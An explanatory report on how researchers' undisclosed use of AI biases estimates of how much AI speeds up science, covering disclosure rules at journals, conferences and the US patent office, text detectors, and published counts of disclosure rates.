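# Undisclosed AI assistance in research and estimates of how much AI speeds up science

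## What is being estimated and where hidden use enters

Researchers in most fields now use AI, mostly large language models, which learn from large amounts of text to write prose, computer code and mathematics on request. Many don't mention it when they publish. He and Bu (2025), in *Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge*, searched the full text of about 75,000 papers from 2023 onwards and found 76 whose authors disclosed AI help with the writing.

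*Undisclosed use* is AI assistance that the published record does not mention, whether or not a rule required disclosure. It makes it harder to estimate how much AI speeds up science. The obvious approach is to compare research done with AI against research done without it, but nobody can sort papers correctly into those two groups when authors don't disclose their AI use.

The estimates are of *research uplift*, which is how much more research people do with AI, or how much faster they do it, than the same people would without it. A group that finishes 13 projects in a year with AI and would have finished 10 without it has an uplift of 13/10 = 1.3, or +30%. It spends 10/13 as long on each project as it would without AI, a reduction of about 23%, so "30% more projects" and "23% less time per project" describe the same effect.

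Anyone can count the 13 the group produced with AI, but nobody can observe the 10 it would have produced that year without it. Every method of measuring uplift estimates the 10 from other groups, earlier years, the researchers' own opinions, or an experiment that withholds AI from part of the work.

The word *uplift* suggests improvement, which the evidence does not always show, so *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids it as a main label. An uplift below 1 is a slowdown. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, recalls METR's 2025 experiment, in which open-source programmers thought AI had sped them up by about 20% when it had slowed them down by about 20%.

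### Who relies on the estimates

Forecasters use estimates of AI speed-up directly in their models. The AI Futures Project, which publishes dated forecasts of AI progress, has a simple model with three inputs: how much AI speeds up programmers at the leading AI companies today, how long it takes for that speed-up minus 1 to double, and the speed-up at which such a company would rather fire its human programmers than stop using AI for coding. One of its forecasters estimates these at 2x, five months and 20x. An error in the estimate of today's speed-up therefore changes the date when the model predicts the third input will be reached.

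AI companies use uplift to decide when stricter safety measures should apply. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the company's safety commitments, has a threshold that concerned AI doubling the rate of progress. Readers pointed out that this could mean doubling either the overall rate of progress in AI capabilities or the productivity of researchers. Version 3.1 of the policy settled on the first meaning.

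Governments have also set targets for scientific productivity. The US Department of Energy (2025) announced the Genesis Mission on 24 November 2025 to double the productivity and impact of American science and engineering within a decade. To credit AI with a doubling, someone will have to estimate what productivity would have been without it.

These estimates matter to science funders partly because they could affect research budgets. In *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research*, Castellacci, Ciarli and colleagues (2026) warn that politicians may cut those budgets if academics show that AI can do a large share of research tasks. They also observe that the research system has no reliable measure of how much of its output involves AI.

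Official assessments acknowledge that the evidence is weak. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says it is unclear how much AI will accelerate AI research, and describes the resulting planning problem for policymakers as extreme. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) says much of the evidence is self-reported by researchers at the leading laboratories, who have an incentive to play up AI's role. It also says the most informative data (productivity metrics, logs of code changes) stays inside those companies.

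Hidden AI use mattered less when models mostly helped with prose, because polishing an abstract's English is not doing the research. Models now also find proofs and run analyses. In October 2026, Contaldi, a physicist at Imperial College London, had an AI agent (a model that carries out many steps with little supervision) collect the data, do the analysis and write the first draft of a paper under his direction (Contaldi 2026). He disclosed this in the abstract. If he hadn't, readers would have had little evidence of the agent's role.

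The paper concerns the growth of arXiv, the server where physicists, mathematicians and computer scientists post their work before publication. Mathematicians posted 3,945 papers there in September 2025 and 8,203 in September 2026, excluding papers listed under computer science. The count alone is not enough to tell how many of the extra papers contain mathematics done by AI, only prose written by AI, or neither.

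### More work, faster work and more valuable work

The comparison of 13 projects with 10 assumes that the projects are alike. In practice, AI changes which projects people take on, so "how much faster" has more than one correct answer.

METR (2026) gives the example of a software engineer with an eight-hour day in a May note on how people shift between tasks. Before AI, the engineer writes four documents and four pull requests (proposed code changes) a day, each taking an hour. AI halves the time a pull request takes but doesn't speed up documents. The engineer still spends four hours on each kind of work, so now finishes four documents and eight pull requests.

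- On the *old tasks*, the work of the day before AI, eight hours shrink to six. The uplift is 8/6, or +33%.
- On the *new tasks*, the work the engineer does now, twelve hours shrink to eight. The uplift is 12/8, or +50%.
- In *value*, the uplift lies somewhere between. If value is the square root of documents times pull requests, it rises from √16 = 4 to √32 ≈ 5.7, or +41%.

The ordering holds for people who divide their time to get the most value from it and who judge correctly where AI helps. The gap widens when AI makes some tasks take almost no time. If pull requests that used to take five hours now take one, the same three measures are +67%, +200% and +124%. People start doing tasks they would never have bothered with before, and a comparison based on how long those tasks used to take counts all those hours as saved by AI.

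Survey answers show the same gap. Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers how much AI had changed their speed and the value of their work. The median answer was a factor of 3 for speed but between 1.4 and 2 for value, depending on how the question was worded. Reading the speed figure as research uplift will overstate the uplift, even if every respondent is honest and accurate.

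Getting from researchers' productivity to the pace of research takes a further step. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa first considers a case in which researchers used to spend half their time coding, AI helps with nothing else, and a line of code is worth what it used to be. Under a standard economic production function (Cobb-Douglas, in which output is a weighted product of the inputs), researcher uplift is then 8^0.5, or about 2.8. Kwa's central guess is nearer 2.5, because AI may write longer code for the same purpose or code that hardly anyone needs.

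AI research also depends on computing power, which does not increase when researchers work faster. Using another researcher's estimate that labour enters with an exponent of 0.55, Kwa converts 2.8 into an overall speed-up of about 1.8. The same laboratory in the same quarter can therefore have a speed-up figure of 8, 2.8 or 1.8, and only the last is an answer to the question in Anthropic's policy.

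### How many use it, how much it does, how much faster the work goes

*Prevalence* is the true share of papers or researchers that used AI. It doesn't determine how much AI speeds up research, though people often infer one from the other. If all hundred researchers at an institute use AI only to check their grammar, prevalence is 100% and uplift is close to zero. If ten of them hand whole analyses to AI and the rest don't use it, prevalence is 10%, but those ten may be working twice as fast.

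The gain in overall output depends on both the speed-up on individual tasks and the share of work done with AI. A 2025 calculation by Tamkin and McCrory, which METR analyzes, gives all three figures. Workers regularly used the Claude chatbot for about 11% of tasks, weighted by wages. Where they used it, the time for a task fell by 80%, a fivefold speed-up. The gain in overall output is then roughly 0.11 × ln 5, about 17%. Any of the three figures could appear in a headline. METR suspects that even 17% is too high, because people use the chatbot for the particular jobs it is good at, while the calculation applies the fivefold speed-up to every job in the same category.

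The tasks left to humans limit how much AI can speed up research. In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, Jones makes the effect of AI on a field depend on the share of research tasks it performs, its productivity at those tasks, and the strength of the bottlenecks. If AI takes over half the work of a project and the other half takes as long as before, the project can go at most twice as fast, even if AI does its half instantly.

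Some evidence suggests that higher adoption does not go with higher output across fields either. In a survey that Contaldi cites, economists and social scientists had the highest adoption of a popular coding agent by February 2026, and mathematicians had the lowest. Yet mathematics had the largest rise in papers above its earlier trend. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar problem at AI companies, where the extent of automation is uncertain and data on its consequences is even scarcer.

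### The chain from use to forecast

An uplift estimate usually passes through four stages:

actual use → recorded use → estimated effect → forecast

Sources such as disclosure statements, survey answers, usage logs and text detectors give a partial record of whether researchers use AI. An analyst compares the people or papers recorded as users with the rest to estimate the effect of AI use. A forecaster then extrapolates that estimate.

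When researchers don't disclose that they used AI, recorded use differs from actual use. This is a form of *misclassification*, which means recording a user of AI as a non-user, or the reverse. The undisclosed users end up in the *comparison group*, the papers or people that the analyst treats as working without AI and compares with the recorded users. Collecting more records of the same kind makes the estimate more precise but does not correct the error.

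Suppose there are 100 research groups, alike except that 50 of them use AI. The users finish 13 projects each and the others 10, so the true uplift is 30%. Only ten of the users disclose it. An analyst who relies on disclosure compares those ten with the other 90 groups, 40 of which also use AI. The 90 groups average (40 × 13 + 50 × 10)/90 ≈ 11.3 projects, so the analyst divides 13 by 11.3 and reports an uplift of about 15%, half the true figure.

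Hidden use causes two errors in estimates of AI's contribution across all research groups, because it lowers both the apparent gain per user and the apparent share of groups using AI. If 50% of groups use AI and it increases their research by 30%, the total increase is 15%. If the record shows only 10% of groups using AI, with a gain of 15%, the estimated increase is 1.5%, which is ten times too low.

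Hidden use can also make the estimate too high. Suppose the 50 users still average 13 projects, but the ten who disclose are the ones AI helped most, with 16 projects each. The 40 who don't disclose then average 12.25, and the comparison group that includes them averages 11. The analyst reports an uplift of about 45% (16/11), when the true figure is 30%. The direction of the error in a comparison of users with non-users therefore depends on how many users don't disclose and whether they differ from those who do.

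Some methods skip the second stage. In an experiment that assigns AI at random, the researchers already know who uses it, provided participants stick to their assignments. A study of total output, like Contaldi's, doesn't need a list of users, but it has to separate the effect of AI from the effects of everything else that changed at the same time.

### When the record comes from a detector

Since disclosures are rare, many researchers use a *detector*, a statistical method or trained classifier that infers AI involvement from the text. Detectors also misclassify papers, and two rates measure how often. *Sensitivity* is the share of AI-written texts that the detector flags, and the *false positive rate* is the share of human-written texts that it flags.

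Suppose a detector with a sensitivity of 80% and a false positive rate of 5% screens 1,000 papers, 300 of which contain AI-written text. It flags 240 of the 300, misses 60, and wrongly flags 35 of the 700 human-written papers. The total is 275 flags, or 27.5%, which is close to the true 30% because the errors partly cancel, but 95 papers are misclassified. That may be tolerable in a study of prevalence, but it is worse in a comparison of users with non-users, because the 60 missed papers are counted as non-users and the 35 false positives as users.

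The same detector would flag 50 papers out of 1,000 even if nobody had used AI. Because it checks only text, it can't detect that a researcher got a proof from a model and wrote it up by hand, and it may well flag a paper whose results are entirely human if a model tidied the English.

### Undisclosed, forbidden and fraudulent

Undisclosed AI use overlaps with forbidden use and with fraud, but a good deal of it is neither. *Forbidden* use breaks a rule of the journal, conference or employer. *Fraud* deceives readers about the research, for instance with invented data, and people committed it long before AI.

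The handbook of NeurIPS (2026), one of the main machine-learning conferences, does not require authors to document spell checkers, grammar suggestions, editing help or basic code assistance. They should describe a language model used to carry out their method if it is an important, original or non-standard part of the approach. An author who had a model write some routine code can follow these rules without mentioning AI.

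Whether the same undisclosed use complies with policy can also change from one year to the next. The publisher Springer Nature used to state, on its policy page *Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, that authors did not need to declare AI-assisted copy editing. Its current *AI Guidance for Researchers, Editors and Reviewers* says that they should. The guidance also does not permit some uses, including fabricating data, citations or results, which is fraud with or without AI, and having a language model generate the core reasoning of a paper without disclosing it. In the second case, the missing disclosure is part of the offence.

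Few journals ban AI outright. Of the 5,114 journals whose policies He and Bu collected in January 2025, 27 prohibited authors from using AI, 3,556 allowed it if authors disclosed it, and 2 allowed it without requiring disclosure. He and Bu could find no policy for the other 1,529. If a journal has no AI policy, authors who don't disclose their AI use aren't breaking any of that journal's own rules on AI.

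Researchers also differ on what they think needs disclosing. The computer scientists in *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research* (2026) thought disclosure less necessary the more a human had been involved in the work. Weaver, Seghers and colleagues, who are drafting a common standard, note that none yet exists.

Whether a journal permits undisclosed AI use matters to an editor but doesn't affect an estimate of uplift, because undisclosed users end up in the comparison group either way. Fraud does affect the estimate, because a paper with invented results adds to the number of finished papers but not to knowledge. An analyst who measures output by counting papers will therefore record some of this fraudulent work as uplift.

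## What authors and inventors are required to disclose

A paper may lack an AI statement because its authors used no AI, because they broke a disclosure rule, or because no rule required a statement. Anyone counting disclosures therefore has to know which rule applied to each paper. The rules differ on which uses authors must disclose, where the statement goes, who can read it, and what happens to authors who leave it out.

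### Which uses authors must state

Medical journals have some of the broadest rules. Many adopt recommendations from the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE). Under ICMJE's *Use of AI by Authors*, journals should require authors to disclose at submission whether they used AI-assisted technologies to produce the work. In January, ICMJE (2026) added a section titled *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Publishing*, under which people should name the tool and what they used it for. Neither text exempts language editing.

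The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a large machine-learning conference, has a *Policy on LLM use for research and writing papers* that requires authors to disclose AI help with proposing hypotheses, designing experiments, implementing methods, proving mathematical claims, translating, interpreting results and several other tasks. ICLR only recommends disclosing AI help with drafting parts of the paper, improving its readability, writing or editing code, brainstorming and finding literature.

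The lists of uses that do and don't require disclosure overlap, so two honest authors can make different statements about the same use. An author whose AI agent wrote the code for an experiment could count that as implementing a method, which requires disclosure, or as creating software code, which doesn't. An author who talked an idea through with a model could count that as either brainstorming or refining a hypothesis.

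The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) asked for less in its 2026 call for papers. It allowed AI in writing and research, and encouraged but did not require authors to explain any notable use of it in their methodology. That wording applied to papers submitted by January 2026. ICML has since released its 2027 call, which Huang, Mairal and colleagues announced in *New Peer Review Policies for ICML 2027*.

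NeurIPS does not require authors in its main track to disclose editing help or basic code assistance from AI. It had a stricter rule for position papers, which argue for a view instead of reporting experiments. The position-paper chairs at NeurIPS (2026) allowed authors to use AI in their research, but in the text only for copy-editing and similar changes. Authors had to state how they had used AI, if at all, including for copy-editing, and attest that they had followed the rule.

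For 2026, FAccT, a conference on fairness, accountability and transparency in computing, prohibited authors from generating text with language models, but allowed help with grammar, formatting and fluency if they disclosed it. *Preparing for FAccT 2027* (Jacobs, Gama and colleagues, 2026) explains that for 2027, authors may generate content with AI if they disclose it. If more FAccT authors disclose AI drafting in 2027, some of them may have already been drafting that way in 2026 without disclosing it.

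### What silence means when editing is exempt

An exemption for language editing changes both the number of disclosures and the meaning of a missing one. Take 1,000 research groups:

- 400 use no AI and finish 10 projects a year.
- 400 use AI only to edit their English and finish 10.5.
- 200 use AI in the research itself and finish 13.

Suppose 600 of 1,000 research groups use AI, 400 of them only for language editing, and every group obeys the disclosure rules. If authors must state every use, 600 groups disclose, and the 400 that don't are all non-users. If the rule exempts language editing, 200 groups disclose, and half of the 800 that don't are AI users. The exemption lowers the disclosure rate from 60% to 20% without any change in how the groups work.

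Springer Nature dropped its disclosure exemption for copy editing. When a publisher drops an exemption like this, disclosures could triple even if authors don't change how they work. Small journals have exemptions too. *Declaration of Generative AI Use*, the policy of a journal on the Turkish platform DergiPark, exempts grammar, spelling and reference checkers.

The exemption makes the disclosure rate a poor measure of prevalence, but it can help with estimating uplift. In this example, using AI in the research raises output by 30%, from 10 projects to 13. Under the exemption, an analyst compares the 200 groups that disclose, which average 13 projects, with the 800 that don't, which average 10.25, and estimates an uplift of 27%. Without the exemption, the 600 groups that disclose average 11.3 projects and the rest average 10, so the estimate is 13%. That is the correct average for all groups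 that use AI for anything, but it is less than half the uplift for groups that use AI in their research.

This advantage shrinks when the exemption covers part of the research, as the NeurIPS exemption for basic code does. Suppose half of the 200 groups use AI only for basic code, and it speeds them up as much as it does the others. Those 100 groups then join the ones that disclose nothing, which now average 10.6 projects, and the estimate falls to 23%.

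### Where the statement goes and who can read it

ICMJE asks authors to disclose AI use in the cover letter, which goes to editors but not readers, and in the appropriate section of the paper. It refers them to its guidance on acknowledgements and methods. An analyst who searches only the acknowledgements will miss the uses that authors describe under methods, and those are more likely to concern the research itself.

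Some publishers ask for a statement that readers can find easily. The Royal Society's *Use of Artificial intelligence (AI) and AI-assisted technologies* requires the published article to include a statement detailing which elements AI generated. The DergiPark journal puts its declaration in a separate section just before the references.

ICLR requires authors to disclose AI use both on the submission form and in a section of the paper, which doesn't count towards the page limit. In the sample wording, authors list the tasks for which they used AI and those for which they did not. An explicit denial is stronger evidence of non-use than silence, although authors can still deny a use falsely. The organisers hope the statements will also inform the field about how AI is affecting research.

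Anyone will be able to read these statements. ICLR makes all submissions to its 2027 conference public, including papers that are rejected or withdrawn after the deadline. This helps analysts because AI use may affect a paper's chance of acceptance, in which case counting only accepted papers would misrepresent AI use among everyone who submitted. NeurIPS makes a rejected paper public only if its authors opt in. In its 2026 call for papers, ICML promised to publish the original submission of each accepted paper alongside the final version, so readers can check whether an explanation of AI use was added only after review.

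Conference organisers sometimes have information about AI use that readers never get. In 2025, NeurIPS told authors that they needn't declare AI use for writing, editing or formatting if it didn't affect the core methodology or originality of the research, but asked them to report that use in a survey.

ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS all let authors post their papers on servers such as arXiv, and the posted version may differ from the submitted one. An analyst who reads only the preprint can miss a disclosure of AI use that the authors made to the conference, and mistakenly count them as non-users in the comparison group.

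### What happens to authors who leave it out

Penalties for not disclosing AI use range from none to retraction. ICMJE warns that nondisclosure may require corrective action and that journals may treat it as misconduct in some circumstances. One journal's policy, reproduced in *Quotes from a Survey on Creativity, Writing, and Reading in the Age of AI*, allows the journal to reject or retract papers whose authors did not disclose AI use. The journal may also ask authors for their prompts and the model's outputs.

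For its 2026 conference, ICLR announced that it would reject without review any paper that made extensive, undisclosed use of language models. Under its current author policy, papers risk rejection for falsehoods, plagiarism or misrepresentation produced by a model. The NeurIPS handbook has general penalties for ethics violations but none specifically for failing to describe AI use. ICML's 2026 policy did not require authors to disclose AI use.

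The NeurIPS position-paper chairs enforced their rule by running the submissions through Pangram, a commercial detector, and scoring each paper by the share of its passages that Pangram classed as AI-generated. They rejected 178 papers, 18.4% of the total. A score of 0.9 was enough for rejection, as was 0.5 if the authors had denied using AI or had declared nothing. They rejected 22 of the papers under the lower threshold.

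According to the chairs' published figures, about 300 other papers scored between 0.5 and 0.8 and stayed in the track. This implies that their authors had declared some AI use and that doing so protected them. Declaring AI use did not protect papers with higher scores, because the track forbade AI-written text even if the author disclosed it. An author who had used a model to draft most of a paper therefore had little to gain from an honest statement.

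For another 123 papers, the chairs asked the authors for evidence. To appeal, these authors had to supply a version history that showed the paper before AI edited it, just after the largest AI edits, and in its final form. They also had to show that AI had added no new substance. The chairs expect such audit trails to become the default. An audit trail would be far more informative to an analyst than a sentence in the acknowledgements, but it covers only the writing of the paper, not the research before it.

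### Mathematics and the Leiden Declaration

Most mathematics papers have no methods section, so mathematicians have no customary place to mention a model that helped with a proof. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (Alper, Barany and colleagues, 2 June 2026) asks them to add a section headed "Tool and computational resource disclosure" to their papers. A 16-member working group developed the text after a conference in Leiden in September 2025.

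A paper's disclosure section should cover language models and other machine-learning systems, as well as proof assistants (programs that check proofs step by step) and other mathematical software. Mathematicians used such software long before language models, so an analyst who counts these sections without reading them will overstate AI use.

The working group's practical reason for disclosure is that reviewers can check a paper more easily if they know which tools its authors used. It also asks authors to search for the earlier work behind a model's output, because the output often lacks citations to the human work it draws on. Authors who can't trace the sources satisfactorily should say so in the paper. That admission could be useful evidence of substantive assistance, since an author who used a model only to polish the prose would have no reason to make it.

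The declaration also covers companies. The working group objects to results that appear in press releases or blog posts without a paper or the information needed to evaluate them. It asks collaborations between mathematicians and industry to meet the same standards as everyone else.

The Leiden Declaration has 4,445 signatories and the endorsement of four institutions: the International Mathematical Union; the Royal Dutch Mathematical Society; the Mathlib Initiative, which supports a library of computer-checked mathematics; and the Institute for Computer-Aided Reasoning in Mathematics at Carnegie Mellon University. Its recommendations are voluntary, and the Carnegie Mellon institute calls them "intentionally modest". The working group does not specify the disclosure section's exact form, sets no penalty, and asks professional organisations to take the lead on publishing rules. Until journals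 adopt such rules, an analyst can conclude very little from a mathematics paper that has no disclosure section.

### Patents and human conception

Companies patent some research they never publish, and economists often use patents to measure inventive output. A US patent application names the inventors but does not have to disclose whether they used AI.

The US Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO) sets out its current rules on inventorship in a two-page notice, *Revised Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions*, published in the Federal Register on 28 November 2025 (90 Fed. Reg. 54636). The notice rescinds the office's February 2024 guidance in full.

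The USPTO's 2024 guidance applied the *Pannu factors* to people working with AI. Courts use this three-part test to decide whether several people are joint inventors. Each person must contribute significantly to conceiving the invention or making it work, make a contribution that is not insignificant compared with the whole invention, and do more than explain existing knowledge in the field. The USPTO now applies the test only when two or more people are involved, so it does not apply to someone who works alone with an AI system, which is not a person and cannot be a joint inventor.

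The USPTO asks only whether that person conceived the invention. Courts define *conception* as forming in the mind "a definite and permanent idea of the complete and operative invention". The inventor must have a particular solution to the problem, not just a general goal or research plan. The idea must also be clear enough that someone with ordinary skill could carry it out without extensive research or experimentation.

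The USPTO compares AI systems to laboratory equipment, software and research databases. It considers them tools of the person who conceived the invention, even when they generate ideas. It presumes that the inventors named on an application are the true ones, and it tells examiners to reject claims in any application that lists an AI system as an inventor. The same rules cover design and plant patents.

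The notice creates no general duty to state that an inventor used AI. If an applicant relies on the filing date of an earlier foreign application that names both a person and an AI system as inventors, the US application must list only the person, omitting the AI system. If the foreign application names only an AI system, the USPTO won't accept the claim to the earlier date.

Patent lawyers disagree about how much the notice changed. Rich and Borella (2025) argue that both sets of guidance rest on the same court decisions, and that the new leadership simply wants examiners to be more flexible and readier to grant patents. Garg and Chagoya Cortés (2026), in *USPTO Issues New Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions (November 2025)*, call the notice a significant policy shift. The USPTO stresses in its alert announcing the notice, *Revised inventorship guidance for AI-assisted inventions*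 (2025), that the legal standard is the same whether or not an inventor used AI. Under all of these readings, applicants can leave AI out of the application.

An older, more general duty may still cover some AI use. Applicants and their attorneys must tell the USPTO anything they know that is material to whether an invention deserves a patent. If they withhold such information to deceive the office, a court can rule the patent unenforceable.

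The law firm Manatt expects disputes over whether patent applicants had to disclose their use of AI. Its *Patent Office Scraps Prior AI-Assisted Inventorship Guidance with New Guidance* suggests that patent holders argue that AI worked like any other software and created no duty of disclosure. It also suggests that they prepare for claims that a model found earlier inventions the applicant should have reported, or that the applicant withheld analyses a model had produced. Even if such claims succeed, they wouldn't oblige every inventor who used a model to mention it, because they concern particular facts that bear on a patent.

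### A molecule that a model proposed

Suppose a chemist wants a drug that blocks an enzyme. She gives a model the enzyme's structure, and it proposes 50 molecules. She picks one because she expects the body to absorb it well. Her laboratory makes it, and it works.

She can reasonably claim to be the inventor. She chose the problem, judged the candidates and settled on a specific structure that a competent laboratory could make. The USPTO accepts that a tool may generate ideas, and courts have long let inventors use other people's ideas and help without naming them as co-inventors.

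A competitor challenging the patent would answer that she began with only a goal, and that the complete molecule first appeared in the model's output. The competitor might point to plant patents, for which the USPTO requires an inventor to have contributed to creating the new variety as well as recognising that it was unique. Plant patent law doesn't decide a case about a molecule, but this requirement shows why choosing from a list might not be enough.

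The USPTO doesn't ask her to say in the application that a model proposed the molecule, and saying so wouldn't strengthen her patent. It would give an examiner a reason to question the presumption that she is the inventor, and it would give the competitor its main argument. If she describes the molecule, how to make it and what it does, and names herself as inventor, the presumption works in her favour. She has good reason not to mention the model unless the duty to disclose material facts applies. That duty is most likely to apply if she knows that no human conceived the molecule, and in that case she could lose the patent by disclosing the model's role.

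She is in a stronger position if she redesigned the molecule, for example by replacing one chemical group to make it less toxic. The finished structure would then have come from her, and disclosing the model's part would be less risky, though she would still gain nothing by doing so.

Lawyers advise inventors to keep private records. Morgan Lewis' *USPTO Issues Revised Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions* (2025) recommends documenting the human contribution and avoiding "naming AI systems in application materials", though this may refer only to naming them as inventors. Mondaq's *USPTO Issues New Guidance on AI-Assisted Inventorship, Rescinding Its 2024 Guidance* advises inventors to record how they trained a system, what prompts they used, and how they analysed or changed the results. It predicts that future cases will depend partly on what inventors can prove they had in mind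 at the time.

The best evidence of what the model contributed may therefore be in the company's files, which outsiders are unlikely to see without a lawsuit. Inventors also keep these files to prove their own contribution, so the files may understate what the model did.

Suppose the company filed eight applications in the year before it adopted the model and 12 in the year after, with the same chemists named on all of them. An analyst who identifies AI-assisted patents by searching for mentions of AI would count all 12 as made without AI. The four extra applications would make the comparison group look more productive and lower the estimated uplift. A count of all the company's applications would show the rise from eight to 12, but the analyst would still have to find out whether AI caused it.

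### What an analyst can learn from each record

None of these records shows how long the same work would have taken without AI. The last column gives the likely error if an analyst estimating how much AI speeds up the research itself treats everyone without a recorded use as a non-user.

| Record | What an analyst can learn | What remains unknown | Likely error in estimated uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
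| Statement of every use (ICMJE) | Which authors report using AI, and often the tool and purpose | How much of the work AI did | Too low, especially if the analyst counts editing as research help |
| Statement by task, with denials (ICLR) | Which research tasks authors say they did with AI and without it | Time saved; coding help that authors chose not to mention | Too low if much of the help was with code |
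| Statement that exempts editing and basic code (NeurIPS) | Important or unusual uses in the method | Prevalence; routine help with code | Slightly too low from hidden editing, more so from hidden coding |
| Voluntary statement (ICML in 2026, Leiden Declaration) | Examples of how some authors used AI | Whether silent authors used it | Too low if many users stay silent; too high if mainly those whom AI helped most speak up |
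| Cover letter or organisers' survey | Editors or organisers can count reported uses | For outsiders, nearly everything | Too low, because outsiders count these users as non-users |
| US patent application (USPTO) | The human inventors and what they claim to have invented | Whether they used AI | Too low when hidden users are in the comparison group |
| Company's private invention records | Prompts, outputs and later human changes, if the company shares them | AI help that inventors had no legal reason to record | Too low if inventors leave out much of the model's help |

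## Counting disclosures and explaining the silence

The 76 disclosures that He and Bu found come from a larger study of whether journals' AI policies change how researchers write. They compared the policies of 5,114 journals, all in the top quarter of a citation ranking, with 5.2 million abstracts those journals published between January 2021 and June 2025. About 70% of the journals had an AI policy in January 2025. By October, nearly 800 more required disclosure.

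He and Bu used the frequency of different adjectives to estimate how much AI-written text the abstracts contained. The estimate rose from 2023 onwards, about as fast in journals with a policy as in journals without one. Monthly growth rates did not differ significantly between the two groups.

To count disclosures, the researchers obtained the full texts of 164,579 papers, 75,172 of them published since 2023. They searched these for terms such as "ChatGPT" and "assist", then used a language model to identify which matching passages disclosed AI help with the writing. In early 2023, only 0.01% of papers disclosed such help. By January–March 2025, the share had reached 0.43%. Two-thirds of the disclosing papers came from journals with an AI policy. Since about 70% of journals had one, the policies don't seem to have made disclosure much more likely, unless those journals published an unusually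 small share of the sampled papers.

In a letter to the journal that published the study, Wang objected that it did not account for when each journal adopted its policy, and some authors may have submitted their papers before there was one. *Reply to Wang* (He and Bu, 2026) accepts this limitation. It says the study assessed the policies as a whole, not the effect of each one, and found that AI writing surged under them while public disclosure stayed rare. The data support that finding, but disclosure might have been even rarer without the policies.

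### What the 40-to-1 ratio measures

He and Bu also divide their estimate of AI content by the disclosure rate. For the first quarter of 2025 the ratio is about 40 to 1, which implies an AI content share of about 17% (40 × 0.43%). The ratio doesn't show that only one in 40 suspected papers admits to AI use, although Times Higher Education's *Fear of stigma blamed* (2026) reported it that way and He and Bu describe it similarly.

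The 17% is an estimate for text pooled from many abstracts, so it could mean that AI wrote 17 of every 100 abstracts in full, or 17% of every abstract. In the first case, 40 papers contain AI text for each one that discloses AI use. In the second, every paper contains AI text, and the ratio is more than 230 to 1.

He and Bu also didn't check whether the papers that disclosed AI use were among those that showed signs of it. Wolfrath, Patel and colleagues (2026) did, in *Rising Prevalence of Detected AI-Generated Text in Medical Literature*, for 7,251 articles in the medical journal *JAMA Network Open*. A commercial detector flagged 195 of the articles, and 15 of the 7,251 disclosed AI help with the writing. Only six articles were in both groups, so about one flagged article in 32 disclosed AI help, rather than the one in 13 that dividing the totals would suggest. False positives could be a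 sizeable part of the 195, because the detector flagged only 2.7% of articles over the whole period and had already flagged up to 2.2% in some months before generative AI became popular.

The other half of the ratio, the 0.43%, understates how many authors disclose. He and Bu counted only statements about writing, in the methods or acknowledgements, so an author who reported using AI for code or data analysis was counted as not disclosing. In their reply they concede that they also missed disclosures in submission systems and cover letters, though they argue that a disclosure readers can't see provides no public transparency. That is a fair point, but those records would still be useful to an analyst who wants to know who used AI.

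Their full texts also came disproportionately from open-access publishers. In *What Changed in Engineering Writing After Generative AI Chat Assistants*, Cokyasar (2026) sampled 12,866 engineering articles, including subscription articles, and weighted them to represent 256 journals. He searched for statements of AI writing help anywhere outside the reference list and read every stored document the search flagged. He found one disclosure in 2023, and disclosure rates of 1.1% in 2024 and 3.7% in 2025.

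Most of these disclosures came from Elsevier, which asks authors for a separate declaration on generative AI. In 2025, 7.0% of the Elsevier articles carried a statement, compared with 2.2% at MDPI, 1.4% at Wiley and none at the American Chemical Society. Cokyasar concludes that the disclosure rate depends largely on whether publishers ask authors to declare AI use, and he thinks the shortage of Elsevier articles in He and Bu's sample probably explains their much lower figure. If 3.7% of papers in all fields had disclosed, the same 17% would give a ratio of less than 5 to 1.

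The ratio also doesn't measure how many authors break the rules. Some authors who disclosed nothing published in journals without an AI policy, and others used AI only for editing that their journal exempted. The ratio is reliable evidence only that far more papers contain AI text than contain a disclosure of it. The true ratio could be well above or well below 40 to 1.

### Why other counts are higher

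Several researchers have counted disclosures in records that He and Bu did not use. Two groups looked at the forms authors fill in when submitting papers to medical journals. Perlis, Flanagin and colleagues, in *Factors Associated With Author and Reviewer Declared Use of AI*, studied 13 JAMA Network journals, which have asked authors about AI since 2023. AlFayyad, Zeegers and colleagues, in *Authors Self-Disclosed Use of Artificial Intelligence in Research Submissions*, studied 49 BMJ Group journals, which made disclosure compulsory in April 2024. *Lexical Diffusion* covers articles published in one ophthalmology journal.

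In *AI and the research assistant*, Fourie (2026) searched working papers, which economists circulate before journal publication, and counted any statement that the authors had used generative AI to produce the paper. The papers came from 23 series from universities, central banks and other institutions, plus the economics section of arXiv.

In computer science, *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research* reports disclosure counts for ICLR 2026 and for EMNLP 2025, a conference on language processing. For *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers*, Leysen, Daniëls and colleagues (2026) read the AI statements in 160 randomly chosen submissions to ICLR 2027, which requires a section on AI use.

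| Papers | Counted by | Period | What counts | Disclosure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published in *JAMA Network Open* | Wolfrath and colleagues | Jan 2022–Mar 2025 | Writing help, in acknowledgements | 0.2% |
| Published in many fields, more often open access | He and Bu | Jan–Mar 2025 | Writing help, in methods or acknowledgements | 0.43% |
| Submitted to JAMA Network journals | Perlis and colleagues | Sep 2023–May 2025 | Answer on the submission form | 2.7% |
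| Published in engineering | Cokyasar | 2025 | Writing help, outside the reference list | 3.7% |
| Published in one ophthalmology journal | *Lexical Diffusion* | Jan 2024–May 2026 | Writing help | 4.4% |
| Submitted to BMJ Group journals | AlFayyad and colleagues | Apr–Nov 2024 | Answer on the submission form | 5.7% |
| Economics working papers | Fourie | Jul–Oct 2026 | Any use in producing the paper | 21.1% |
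| Accepted at EMNLP 2025 | *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research* | 2025 | Disclosure statement | 40% |
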